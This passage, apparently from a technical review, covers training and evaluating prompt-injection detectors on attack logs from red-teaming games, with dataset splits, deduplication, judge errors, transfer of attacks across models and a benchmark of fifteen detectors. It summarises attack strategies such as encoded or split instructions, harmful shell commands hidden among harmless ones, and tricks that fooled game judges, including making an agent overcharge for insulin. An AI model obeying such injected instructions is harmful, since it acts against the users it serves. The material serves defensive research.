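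Part of this drop may come from how the AUC is calculated. It compares scores from 17 classifiers trained on different data, and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for each. Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, avoids this comparison. The middle column below uses each dataset's own test set, after training on other examples from the same source.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training includes the source | Accuracy when training leaves it out |
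|---|---|---|
| Mosscap and Gandalf (all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| LLMail-Inject (all attacks) | No separate test set | 71.4% |
| Enron emails (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The detector therefore missed about one in five password attacks and more than one in four LLMail-Inject emails when it had not trained on those games. When it had not trained on Enron, the share of genuine office emails it flagged as attacks rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, which is just as bad for anyone building an email agent. This is probably because most of the other emails in the benchmark are attacks, so without Enron the detector learns to associate the email format itself with attacks.

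Detection in both games also depended heavily on the layer and reading position used. Across the settings Fomin tried, it ranged from 63% to 86% for Mosscap and from 24% to 84% for LLMail-Inject. The best setting for Mosscap was the worst for LLMail-Inject, so a developer who tuned a detector on Mosscap's password attacks could have ended up with one that missed about three quarters of the LLMail-Inject attack emails.

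Training on more attacks of the same general class did not reliably help either. Detection of LLMail-Inject emails improved by about 10 points when Fomin also removed the two other datasets of indirect injections from training.

### How much the detector relies on the source

Fomin tested how easily a detector could exploit a prompt's source by training another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, since a password attack and a trivia question differ in content. The result shows that prompts contain enough information to identify their source, but it doesn't prove that the detector uses that information.

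For more direct evidence, he used a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few dozen of these are active at once, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as role-play or encoded text. He trained the detector on these features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets).

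If a feature's weight drops from 4 to 0.8 when Mosscap is left out, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin called features with retention below 0.5 shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma, a larger model from Google. Of Llama's 14 shortcuts, six depended on Mosscap and three on LLMail-Inject.

The exact percentage means little, because moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 changes Llama's share from 14% to 56%. The measure could also penalize a useful feature. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that detects those attacks will lose weight when that dataset is removed, even though it responds to the attack itself.

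Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, since other features carried much the same information. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including giving small datasets more weight and training the detector so that its internal representation concealed the source. Their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. Deleting 16 random directions did almost nothing, so the source information seems to overlap with information the detector needs. Deleting the source directions raised detection of LLMail-Inject by 21 points but lowered detection of attacks in another dataset by 34.

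Fomin did not establish how much of the gap comes from artifacts and how much from real differences between attacks. Either cause is disappointing for a developer who wants a detector to work on the next game, but the remedies differ. Developers would need better harmless examples to deal with artifacts and more varied attacks to deal with new kinds of attack.

### Controlling position and vocabulary

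A developer who writes the data can rule out some accidental cues from the start. For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 5,441 artificial prompts, most of which give the model a task and a quoted document. Each of these has an added instruction inside or after the document, which may be an attack, such as a request to reveal hidden instructions, or harmless, such as a request to correct a date. A rule that labeled every instruction inside the document an attack would be right only 54.4% of the time. Harmless instructions also use typical attack verbs, and a separate category contains innocent questions about topics such as overriding a default setting.

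Akhi then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model often used for detectors. It scored 100% on a randomly held-out tenth of the training pool, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The overlap may come more from the small number of task descriptions than from copied attacks, but the test was too easy in either case.

In the harder test, Akhi left three types of attack out of the training data and used new documents and instructions. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The detector still caught every attack of the familiar types, but only 18.2% of those that used encoded, reversed or otherwise disguised text. It caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces. It caught 22.2% of injections that people had written for another public dataset.

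Adding 24 of the disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. But on a further test with new kinds of encoding, the detector passed 9.3% of the harmless encoded text, down from 92.0%. Akhi had balanced position and vocabulary, but the encoded training examples were all attacks, so encoding became a cue for attacks. ProtectAI v2, the best published detector on the main test, passed only 12% of the harmless encoded text.

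The study shows that when the data includes a few attacks in a new format, it also needs harmless examples in that format. The study didn't compare its detector with one trained on an unbalanced version of the same data, so it doesn't show how much the controls helped.

### Ways to split a log

How demanding a split is depends on what it keeps out of training. In the hypothetical log below, four players made 12 successful attacks, and attacks that share a template are near-copies. Chen copied the false header from Ana.

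| Attack | Player | Week | Template | Scenario | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1 | False header | Email | Model 1 |
| 2 | Ana | 1 | False header | Email | Model 2 |
| 3 | Ana | 2 | False header | Shop | Model 1 |
| 4 | Ana | 2 | False header | Shop | Model 2 |
| 5 | Ana | 3 | False header | Coding | Model 1 |
| 6 | Ben | 1 | Urgent favor | Email | Model 1 |
| 7 | Ben | 2 | Urgent favor | Email | Model 2 |
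| 8 | Ben | 3 | Urgent favor | Shop | Model 1 |
| 9 | Chen | 2 | False header | Email | Model 1 |
| 10 | Chen | 3 | Fake error | Coding | Model 2 |
| 11 | Dana | 3 | Fake error | Coding | Model 1 |
| 12 | Dana | 3 | Invented policy | Shop | Model 2 |

Suppose a random split holds out three attacks. The false header appears six times, so at least three copies always stay in training. A held-out urgent favor has no copy in training only if the other two are also in the test, which has a probability of 1/55. For a held-out fake error, the probability is 2/11. The invented policy is always new. The expected share of test attacks without a near-copy in training is therefore

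(6 × 0 + 3 × 1/55 + 2 × 2/11 + 1 × 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.12.

On average, 88% of the test attacks have a near-copy in training. How well the other splits do depends on how players reused templates.

| Split | Held out | Near-copy in training | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three attacks | 88% on average | More of the same attacks |
| By attacker | Ana | 5 of 5 | People absent from the log |
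| By date | Week 3 | 2 of 5 | Attacks that come later |
| By template | Fake error | 0 of 2 | Attacks with new wording or structure |
| By scenario | Coding | 1 of 3 | A new task, tool or injection point |
| By target model | Model 2 | 4 of 5 | Attacks recorded against another model |
| By game | All 12, after training on another log | None, if the games share no attacks | New rules, goals and players together |

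A random split is still useful for finding bugs in the training code, but its score is a poor basis for claims about new attacks, since even partial overlap between the training and test data inflates results. When *Chasing Shadows* (2025) added a fifth of the test set to the training data for detectors of vulnerable software, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The overlap can be large in a raw log. For example, exact repeats make up more than half of LLMail-Inject's 461,640 submissions.

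Splitting by attacker requires an identifier for each player. The log in *Tensor Trust* (2023) includes ID numbers for the attacker and defender and the time of each attack. LLMail-Inject identifies teams, so a split has to keep whole teams together. In the example, holding out Ana fails because Chen's single copy stays in the training data, while holding out Ben leaves no near-copies there. After choosing which players to hold out, a developer should therefore remove near-copies of the test attacks from the training data, and repeat the split with different players.

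Splitting the data by date imitates deployment, where a defense trained on past attacks has to handle later ones. LLMail-Inject can be split between its first phase, which ended on February 3, 2025, and its second, which began on March 13. Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked second-phase players from resubmitting earlier attacks or close paraphrases, which removes much of the leakage. But they also strengthened the defenses and dropped two of the four levels for the second phase, so any change in a detector's performance could have several causes.

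Splitting by template requires deciding what counts as a template, a problem that also arises when counting kinds of attack. When whole types of attack were missing from training, the detector Akhi tested caught fewer than one in five disguised attacks. After Akhi added the 24 examples, it caught every attack in a test that used other opening phrases and encodings. "New template" could describe either test, so researchers should report how different the held-out attacks were from those in training.

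Gray Swan's logs cover more than 40 scenarios, so they are well suited to a split by scenario. LLMail-Inject is less useful for this because all its levels involve the same email assistant. Even with a split by scenario, the same attack template can appear on both sides, since one player's template beat 21 of the Arena's scenarios.

The target model affects which attacks players write. In LLMail-Inject, direct instructions worked on Phi-3, while GPT-4o-mini usually required text that appeared to fit the user's task. Training on attacks against one model and testing on attacks against the other therefore partly tests whether a defense handles a different style of attack. For a detector, it tests only that, because the detector's input doesn't identify the model the attacker targeted. A developer training the agent itself also has to run the attacks on the new model.

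Holding out a whole game, as Fomin did, is the best of these tests for cues that come from the rules, because a phrase or password shared by the entire log can't help on a game with a different goal. But it changes almost everything at once, so when performance drops, the developer can't tell which change was responsible. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which covers detectors for leaks of confidential text, uses four test sets to separate two possible causes: familiar attacks on familiar content, familiar attacks on new content, new attack templates on familiar content, and new attack templates on new content. The same design works for templates and scenarios in a game log.

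Harmless examples should also be split by source. If the test attacks come from a new source but the harmless emails come from the same collection as in training, the false-positive rate will look too low. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, tested on every pairing of one held-out attack source with one held-out harmless source. He also chose the detector's settings by repeating this procedure inside the training data. Fomin chose the layers for most of his models by held-out accuracy, so those results may be slightly too favorable.

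### Checks to run before training

Most of these checks need only a simple classifier and take minutes, so they are worth running before any expensive training.

1. Train a classifier on a fragment that shouldn't reveal the label, such as the first 50 characters, the system prompt, the user's task or just the length. If it beats the rate for always choosing the more common label, there is a cue to find.
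2. Train another classifier to name the source of each example. If it succeeds, look at the words it relies on, mask those that come from the game's rules, and try again.
3. List the words most closely tied to each label, as described below.
4. Search for near-copies between the proposed training and test sets.
5. Train a cheap draft of the detector under both a random split and the split that matches the intended use. A large gap means that the random score is not worth reporting.
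6. Feed the draft single words, as Li and Liu did. Then move harmless instructions to the end of the text, or add trigger words to them, and see whether its answers change.

For the word list, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [share of examples with both the word and the label ÷ (share with the word × share with the label)].

Suppose half of the examples are attacks, 2% of all examples contain "override", and 1.8% of all examples are attacks that contain it. The ratio is 0.018 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 1.8, so the word appears in attacks 1.8 times as often as it would by chance. The researchers added 100 to each count before calculating the ratios so that words seen only a few times would not dominate the list.

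Narendra's audit is a reasonable model for the near-copy search. He measured the share of test examples that had a run of 13 words in common with the training data, and the share that were very close in meaning to a training example, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 between their embeddings. A source failed if it exceeded 5% on either measure. AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, passed the word test but failed the similarity test at about 15%.

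This audit compares whole sources, so it would not find near-copies within one log. It also can't match attacks shorter than 13 words, which are probably common in password games. For a game log, it makes sense to mask the required phrase or address, group attacks whose similarity to each other is above the threshold, and assign each group entirely to training or testing. The right threshold will vary between games, so someone should read a sample of pairs above and below it.

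After finding a cue, the developer can randomize it or balance it. Passwords, addresses and required phrases are easy to randomize, but the harmless examples need to contain the same kinds of strings. If many attacks share a system prompt, the developer can run ordinary questions under that prompt and label them harmless. Balancing a format takes more work because someone has to find or write harmless emails, code comments and encoded files that resemble the attacks.

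## Which logged attacks to keep

A log that passes these checks still contains attacks that add little to training or harm it. Many are copies, some worked once by luck, some fooled the judge rather than the agent, and others work only on weak models. A developer can find most of them by grouping similar attacks, checking the judge's verdicts and rerunning the attacks.

### Copies

Dziemian and colleagues used MD5, a function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, to find exact copies in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, so reworded copies stayed in the log. The organizers compared attacks only within the same model and scenario, so a text that a player sent to ten models appears in the log ten times.

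Comparing embeddings catches many reworded copies, but someone has to choose how similar two attacks must be to count as copies. When Gray Swan's researchers looked for families of attacks, they set the cosine similarity threshold at 0.9 for the 2025 challenge and 0.8 for the Arena. They linked pairs above the threshold and treated each connected set as one family. If attack A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join one family even if A and C have little in common. The Arena's largest family had an average similarity of 0.92, so its members are near-copies. Another family, made up of attacks that imitate formal documents, averaged only 0.83, and a developer should read a few of those before deleting any.

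Abdelnabi and colleagues set the threshold less arbitrarily when they blocked players in LLMail-Inject's second phase from reusing old attacks. They paraphrased text from the first phase with a program, then used the paraphrases to calibrate a separate threshold for each sentence. They also clustered the logged prompts by their words, and one method left 92,615 prompts, about 45% of the distinct ones, outside any group. A log full of copies can therefore still contain many unusual attacks.

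Exact copies are worth counting before they are deleted, because each one is another trial of the same attack. If a player sent one text to the same model eight times and it worked twice, it probably works about a quarter of the time. Such estimates tend to be too high, though, because players stop once an attack works. If an attack works 10% of the time and players resend it until it succeeds, dividing one success by each player's number of tries gives 26% on average.

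### Lucky successes

An attack that worked once may fail when rerun. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again, and the rate was similar on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

That is still far better than chance. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about 0.5% of the successful attacks would have worked again, so many of the successes on Opus must have come from attacks that work fairly often.

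A single recorded success doesn't show whether an attack works reliably or succeeded by luck. Suppose players make 100 attempts with an attack that works 60% of the time and 3,000 attempts with attacks that work 2% of the time. Each group adds about 60 successes to the log. If someone reruns all 120 once, about 36 from the first group and one from the second will work again, or 31% overall.

It is better to record a probability. The developer reruns each attack several times and leaves the original success out of the count, since the attack is only on the list because of that success. With few reruns the raw share is unreliable. An attack that works in one of five could have a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. A simple correction pulls the estimate toward the average for similar attacks:

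estimated probability = (successes in reruns + m × r) ÷ (reruns + m),

where r is the average success rate of similar attacks on rerun, and m is how many reruns that average should count for. With r = 30% and m = 4, an attack that works five times out of five gets 69%, and one that never works gets 13%.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) make a similar distinction between an attack's strength and its success in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreaks from each of 20 open models, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1. Strength is the average of an attack's ten scores on a model, and success is the highest. A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful response therefore has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Strength on one model helped predict success on another, and predicted it better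 when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule, which admits an attack to a dataset only if it succeeds on every one of several tries. This removes lucky successes, but also attacks that a defense needs to stop. With ten tries, an attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being admitted, and one that works half the time has almost no chance. Yet someone who sends an injection with a 10% success rate to 20 independent agents has an 88% chance of hijacking at least one. The training data should therefore include unreliable attacks, labeled with their success rates.

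### Wrong verdicts

Some attacks recorded as successes actually failed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models and judged the responses in three ways in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. One kind, which translates a harmful request into languages such as Zulu, succeeded on 96% of requests according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed from one target model, the model just translated the request back into English. The language model used as a judge may also have made mistakes, and the study had no human labels to check it against.

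Even a small error rate in the judge matters because successes are so rare. If 3% of attempts pass the judge, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, about a third of the recorded successes are false. A player who makes 100 failed attempts at a scenario has a 63% chance of getting at least one past such a judge. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each harmful request 100 times without a jailbreak, the phrase-matching judge reported success on every request and the language-model judge on half.

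Players also look for a judge's mistakes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes several cases from the 2025 challenge. One player had to make an agent write French against its rules, and did so with a single loanword repeated many times. Others supplied the forbidden content themselves, in encoded form. Another scenario required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a player convinced it that the product was ten times as concentrated as it was, so the price seemed fair. This last attack broke the game's rules, but a developer may still want to keep it, because the agent did overcharge.

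The 2025 organizers let players appeal a verdict, first to a stronger model and then to a human. Players have no reason to appeal a false success, so the organizers filtered the successes with a stricter judge before building a benchmark from the log. They then sampled up to five attacks for each model in each scenario, 4,700 in total. A developer can do the same, preferably with a different judge from the game's, because players have already found ways to fool the game's judge.

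Language models used as judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. This setting makes verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

### How attacks did on other models

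The reruns in the Arena were part of a larger transfer experiment. Dziemian and colleagues ran all 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark once on each of the 13 models in the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off. For four models that can't read images, they left out the scenarios in which the agent operates a screen, which reduced the number of attacks to 2,449.

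The attacks succeeded least often on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5%) and most often on Qwen3 VL (53%). Gemini 3 Pro (16%) was much more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). How widely an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50%, on rerun | 44–81% |
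| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The overall 2.5% attack success rate on Opus includes the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes came from those 44, so the rate for attacks that had succeeded only against other models is at most about 1.7%.

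The 2025 challenge showed the same asymmetry. Attacks that had beaten o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the widest range of models, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) gives transfer rates there of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

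Results for LLMail-Inject vary much more. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models released later or not used in the game, the attacks triggered an unauthorized email 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) replayed 2,018 distinct attacks that had fully succeeded in the game, and only about 7% worked. Its test was stricter because it required the exact message the attacker wanted, and the attacks it replayed had all evaded the game's detectors, which seems to make an attack weaker. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the model called its email tool for about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged but only 4% of those that got past. This difference is another reason to keep flagged attacks when training the agent.

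The few attacks that transferred were often the same ones from model to model. In Russinovich's test, 62 attacks succeeded against both of two unrelated models, when about 8 would be expected by chance.

A template can also work in many scenarios. One simulation template succeeded in 21 of the Arena's 41 scenarios and on nine models. Its author adapted the text to each scenario, so this is evidence about the template rather than any single text. In the 2025 challenge, an attacker could reuse one template by swapping in a new harmful request. That template worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R.

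An attack that works on many models may still suit only one kind of agent. In the Arena, tool use, coding and computer use shared only one leading strategy, which was hiding a harmful shell command among harmless ones. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding, so a developer who keeps the attacks with the highest overall success rates will drop coding attacks first.

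### Whether robust models reveal more general weaknesses

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies. The table also fits a simpler explanation, in which each attack has a certain strength and works on any model whose resistance is lower. Opus would have the highest resistance, so any attack that works on Opus would work on the rest, while most attacks that work on Qwen3 VL would be too weak for Opus. This would produce the asymmetry even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness.

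This explanation probably isn't complete either. An attack that works on Opus at least half the time should work at least that often on any weaker model, but on one model the rate was 44%. With only 44 attacks, though, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%.

The choice of scenarios could matter too. Players broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and every model may be easy to break in those. A fairer test would compare the attacks on Opus with attacks on other models in the same scenarios.

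Another problem, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge, is that players could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for the next. If someone develops an attack on Qwen3 VL and later uses it to beat Opus, its success on Qwen3 VL is not transfer from Opus.

The experiment also reran only successful attacks. An attack that failed on Opus might work on every other model, but it could enter the sample only if a player had also succeeded with it on another model. Most of the sampled attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models, with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Opus. A more even mix would have raised the overall success rates.

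Studies of automated jailbreaks give mixed support. On the favorable side, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that attackers trained against stronger models transferred better, and that training against two different models helped further. *AnchorRep* (2026) studied strings that a program appends to a harmful request and optimizes until the model complies. The less successfully optimized strings worked better on new requests, perhaps because the others had become too specialized. How well the strings carried over also depended strongly on the model, which the paper attributes to insufficient safety training rather than a basic property of language models.

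For choosing attacks, the explanation matters less than the pattern. An attack that beats the most robust model available will probably beat many others.

### From transfer to training

Transfer experiments measure how well one attack works against many models, so they don't show whether a defense built from that attack would protect a model against others. An attack that works widely probably exploits a weakness that many models share, so a model that learns to resist it might also resist other attacks. But the model might equally learn only to recognize the attack's template. For example, a model could train on all 63 attacks in the Arena's largest family and learn only to reject fake control panels.

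Nobody seems to have published a test comparing models trained on widely working attacks with models trained on narrow ones. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each kind, using equal numbers of attacks matched for scenarios, length and number of families, and train a third copy on a random sample. They could then test all three on attacks from new players in new scenarios. The result is uncertain, because in the question-answering experiments, training only on questions that fooled a model gave worse results on outside material than training on a random sample from the same writers.

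Outsiders would struggle to run this test, because organizers hold back their best attacks. The Arena's organizers published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL but had not transferred to any closed model. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes a game from Lakera that collected 10,935 successful attacks on agents. The researchers resubmitted all of them to the game's seven models and picked the seven attacks with the highest average score in each of 30 test settings. They withheld these 210 attacks, which averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the ones they released. Withholding the strongest attacks is reasonable because they would help attackers, but it means that a developer who trains only on public logs will mostly see weaker ones.

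### A selection procedure

The steps below that take the least effort come first, so that fewer attacks need the more demanding reruns. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above, and the exact numbers are guesses.

1. Merge exact copies across the whole log. For each text, keep the number of tries, successes and players.
2. Check the successes again, with a program where possible and otherwise with a stricter judge than the game's. Read 200 of those that pass. If none is wrong, the error rate is probably below 1.5%.
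3. Group reworded copies into families. Keep up to five attacks from each, from different scenarios and players if possible.
4. Run each remaining attack five times on the model that needs defending and on three others, including the most robust one available. Record the success rate on each model separately.
5. Select within each kind of agent, such as email or coding. Take half of the attacks from those that work on most models, and draw the rest at random from the other successes and from genuine attacks that failed.

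The first three steps might reduce a log like the Arena's from 8,648 successful attacks to 2,000. Running each of those five times on four models would take 40,000 runs, about as many as the Arena's transfer experiment. Running all 8,648 five times on 15 models would take about 650,000 runs. The transfer experiments for the 2025 challenge cost around $1,000, so 40,000 runs should be affordable, although long tasks and expensive models would raise the cost. Reading 200 attacks at three minutes each takes ten hours.

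The software may be the harder part. Each rerun needs the scenario's simulated tools and the conversation up to the injection, and companies sometimes retire the model that a player attacked. The Arena and LLMail-Inject organizers have published code for running their scenarios. A developer with only a list of attack texts would have to rebuild the scenarios first.

If the budget is too small for all of this, the runs on other models are the first thing to cut. Removing copies and false successes makes the data more accurate, while the benefit of favoring attacks that work on many models is still unproven.

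## Training a detector on logged attacks

A detector scores each tool output, such as an email or a web page. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the text, or stops and asks the user. The agent doesn't have to change, so a detector is usually the quickest way to use the selected attacks. The developer still has to find harmless examples, decide what text surrounds each attack and choose the threshold.

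### What goes into the training data

The positive examples should include every genuine attack, whether or not it worked, because success depends on the model and its other defenses, which the detector can't see. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained classifiers to predict from an email's text whether it would get past the defenses in LLMail-Inject. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.91 on a random split, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when trained on the first phase and tested on the second, which had stronger defenses.

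The log usually stores an attack as the player typed it, but an agent receives it inside other data, such as one description field in a list of ten calendar entries with names, dates and identifiers. A detector trained on bare attacks has had no examples of such data, with or without an attack in it.

Most of the harmless text has to come from outside the attack log. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Lakera's researchers took ordinary prompts from a general dataset and wrote 60 borderline ones by hand, but they note that such data should ideally come from the application itself. LLMail-Inject includes only 203 harmless emails. Even text of the same general kind as the application's may not be similar enough. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors trained on documents from one question-answering dataset caught most attacks in documents from another,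 but also flagged too many of the second dataset's harmless documents.

To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs, then count how many attacks score above that threshold.

### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Liu (2026) made this comparison in *Passing the Test You Trained On* for 15 released detectors and two general-purpose language models used as judges. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to classify whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

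The test material came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that works with email, travel bookings, a bank account and office chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA puts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions, and has no agent.

AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls with no language model and no attack, and recorded 339 tool outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Nobody had to label them because none could contain an attack.

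Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data and ran the same calls again, so any output that differed from its clean version had to contain an attack. He had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labeled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. For AgentDojo, he used the benchmark's own attack templates. τ-bench has none, so he added 62 instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

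The table shows nine of the 17 systems. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the other three use the threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs in that test.

| System | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
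| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | Not reported | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
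| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a detector's rank on BIPIA was almost no help in predicting its rank on AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28.

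False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too (rank correlation 0.67). Tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed these false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated. So many harmless outputs score that high that a threshold letting 99% of them through catches only 2.1% of the attacks.

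The detection rates are less certain than the table suggests. AgentDojo's main test had 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determine where the 1% threshold falls. The Llama judge's rate of 55.3% has a 95% interval of 27% to 75%. Liu also chose the thresholds on the same harmless outputs he used for the test, which favors the detectors. All the attacks came from fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more attacks past it, so the rates are upper bounds.

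### Why the form of the training inputs matters

PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it, including whole emails and tables containing attacks. His test used only attacks from the half of BIPIA that PIGuard had not trained on. But these attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document, so the 95.1% score is for material similar to the training data.

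PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but as short prompts, each paired with a generic task sentence. When Liu put the instructions into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an instruction apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new. With only nine unseen instructions, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but if PIGuard had learned to recognize the 53, it should have done much better on them.

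Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched that part of its training data for attacks from AgentDojo, BIPIA and InjecAgent and found none, although the search could find only exact copies. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that are similar in form to its training inputs.

The comparison between detectors is weaker evidence for this than the comparison within PIGuard, because the detectors differ in other ways. For example, Horizon-Labs can process 2,048 tokens at once and PIGuard only 512, so PIGuard never processed the end of a long output. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also complicates the comparison, because it caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, although its documentation doesn't mention training on agent data. Meta hasn't published enough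 about the training data to explain this result.

A developer training a detector on attacks from a game log should put them inside the kind of text that the detector will screen. An easy, direct test of this approach would be to train one detector on the bare attacks and another on the same attacks inside tool outputs, with matching harmless examples for each, and compare them on a new agent.

Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes attacks whose goal is an unrelated but harmless task, like the request for a soup recipe in an email summary. PIGuard caught 93% of these, while the next best detector caught 39% and every other system at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions, so different instructions might have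 closed that gap. When Fomin tried four prompts for a judge, detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

### From a game to an agent

Two groups have trained detectors on attacks from games and tested those detectors on material from agents. Both used LLMail-Inject, whose data anyone can download. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Gray Swan shares the Arena's full data only with government institutes, and shares part of it with the companies whose models were tested.

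Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, had a language model rewrite 272 LLMail-Inject attack emails without the injection, producing 272 matching harmless emails. Their three detectors use a language model's internal values rather than reading the text directly. Two use attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The first averages the share of attention that falls on the user's request, and the second gives a separate weight to each of the hundreds of attention heads, the components that compute attention. The third uses the model's activations. The table shows the average AUC over five small open models.

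| What the detector uses | Trained and tested on LLMail-Inject | Trained on LLMail-Inject, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
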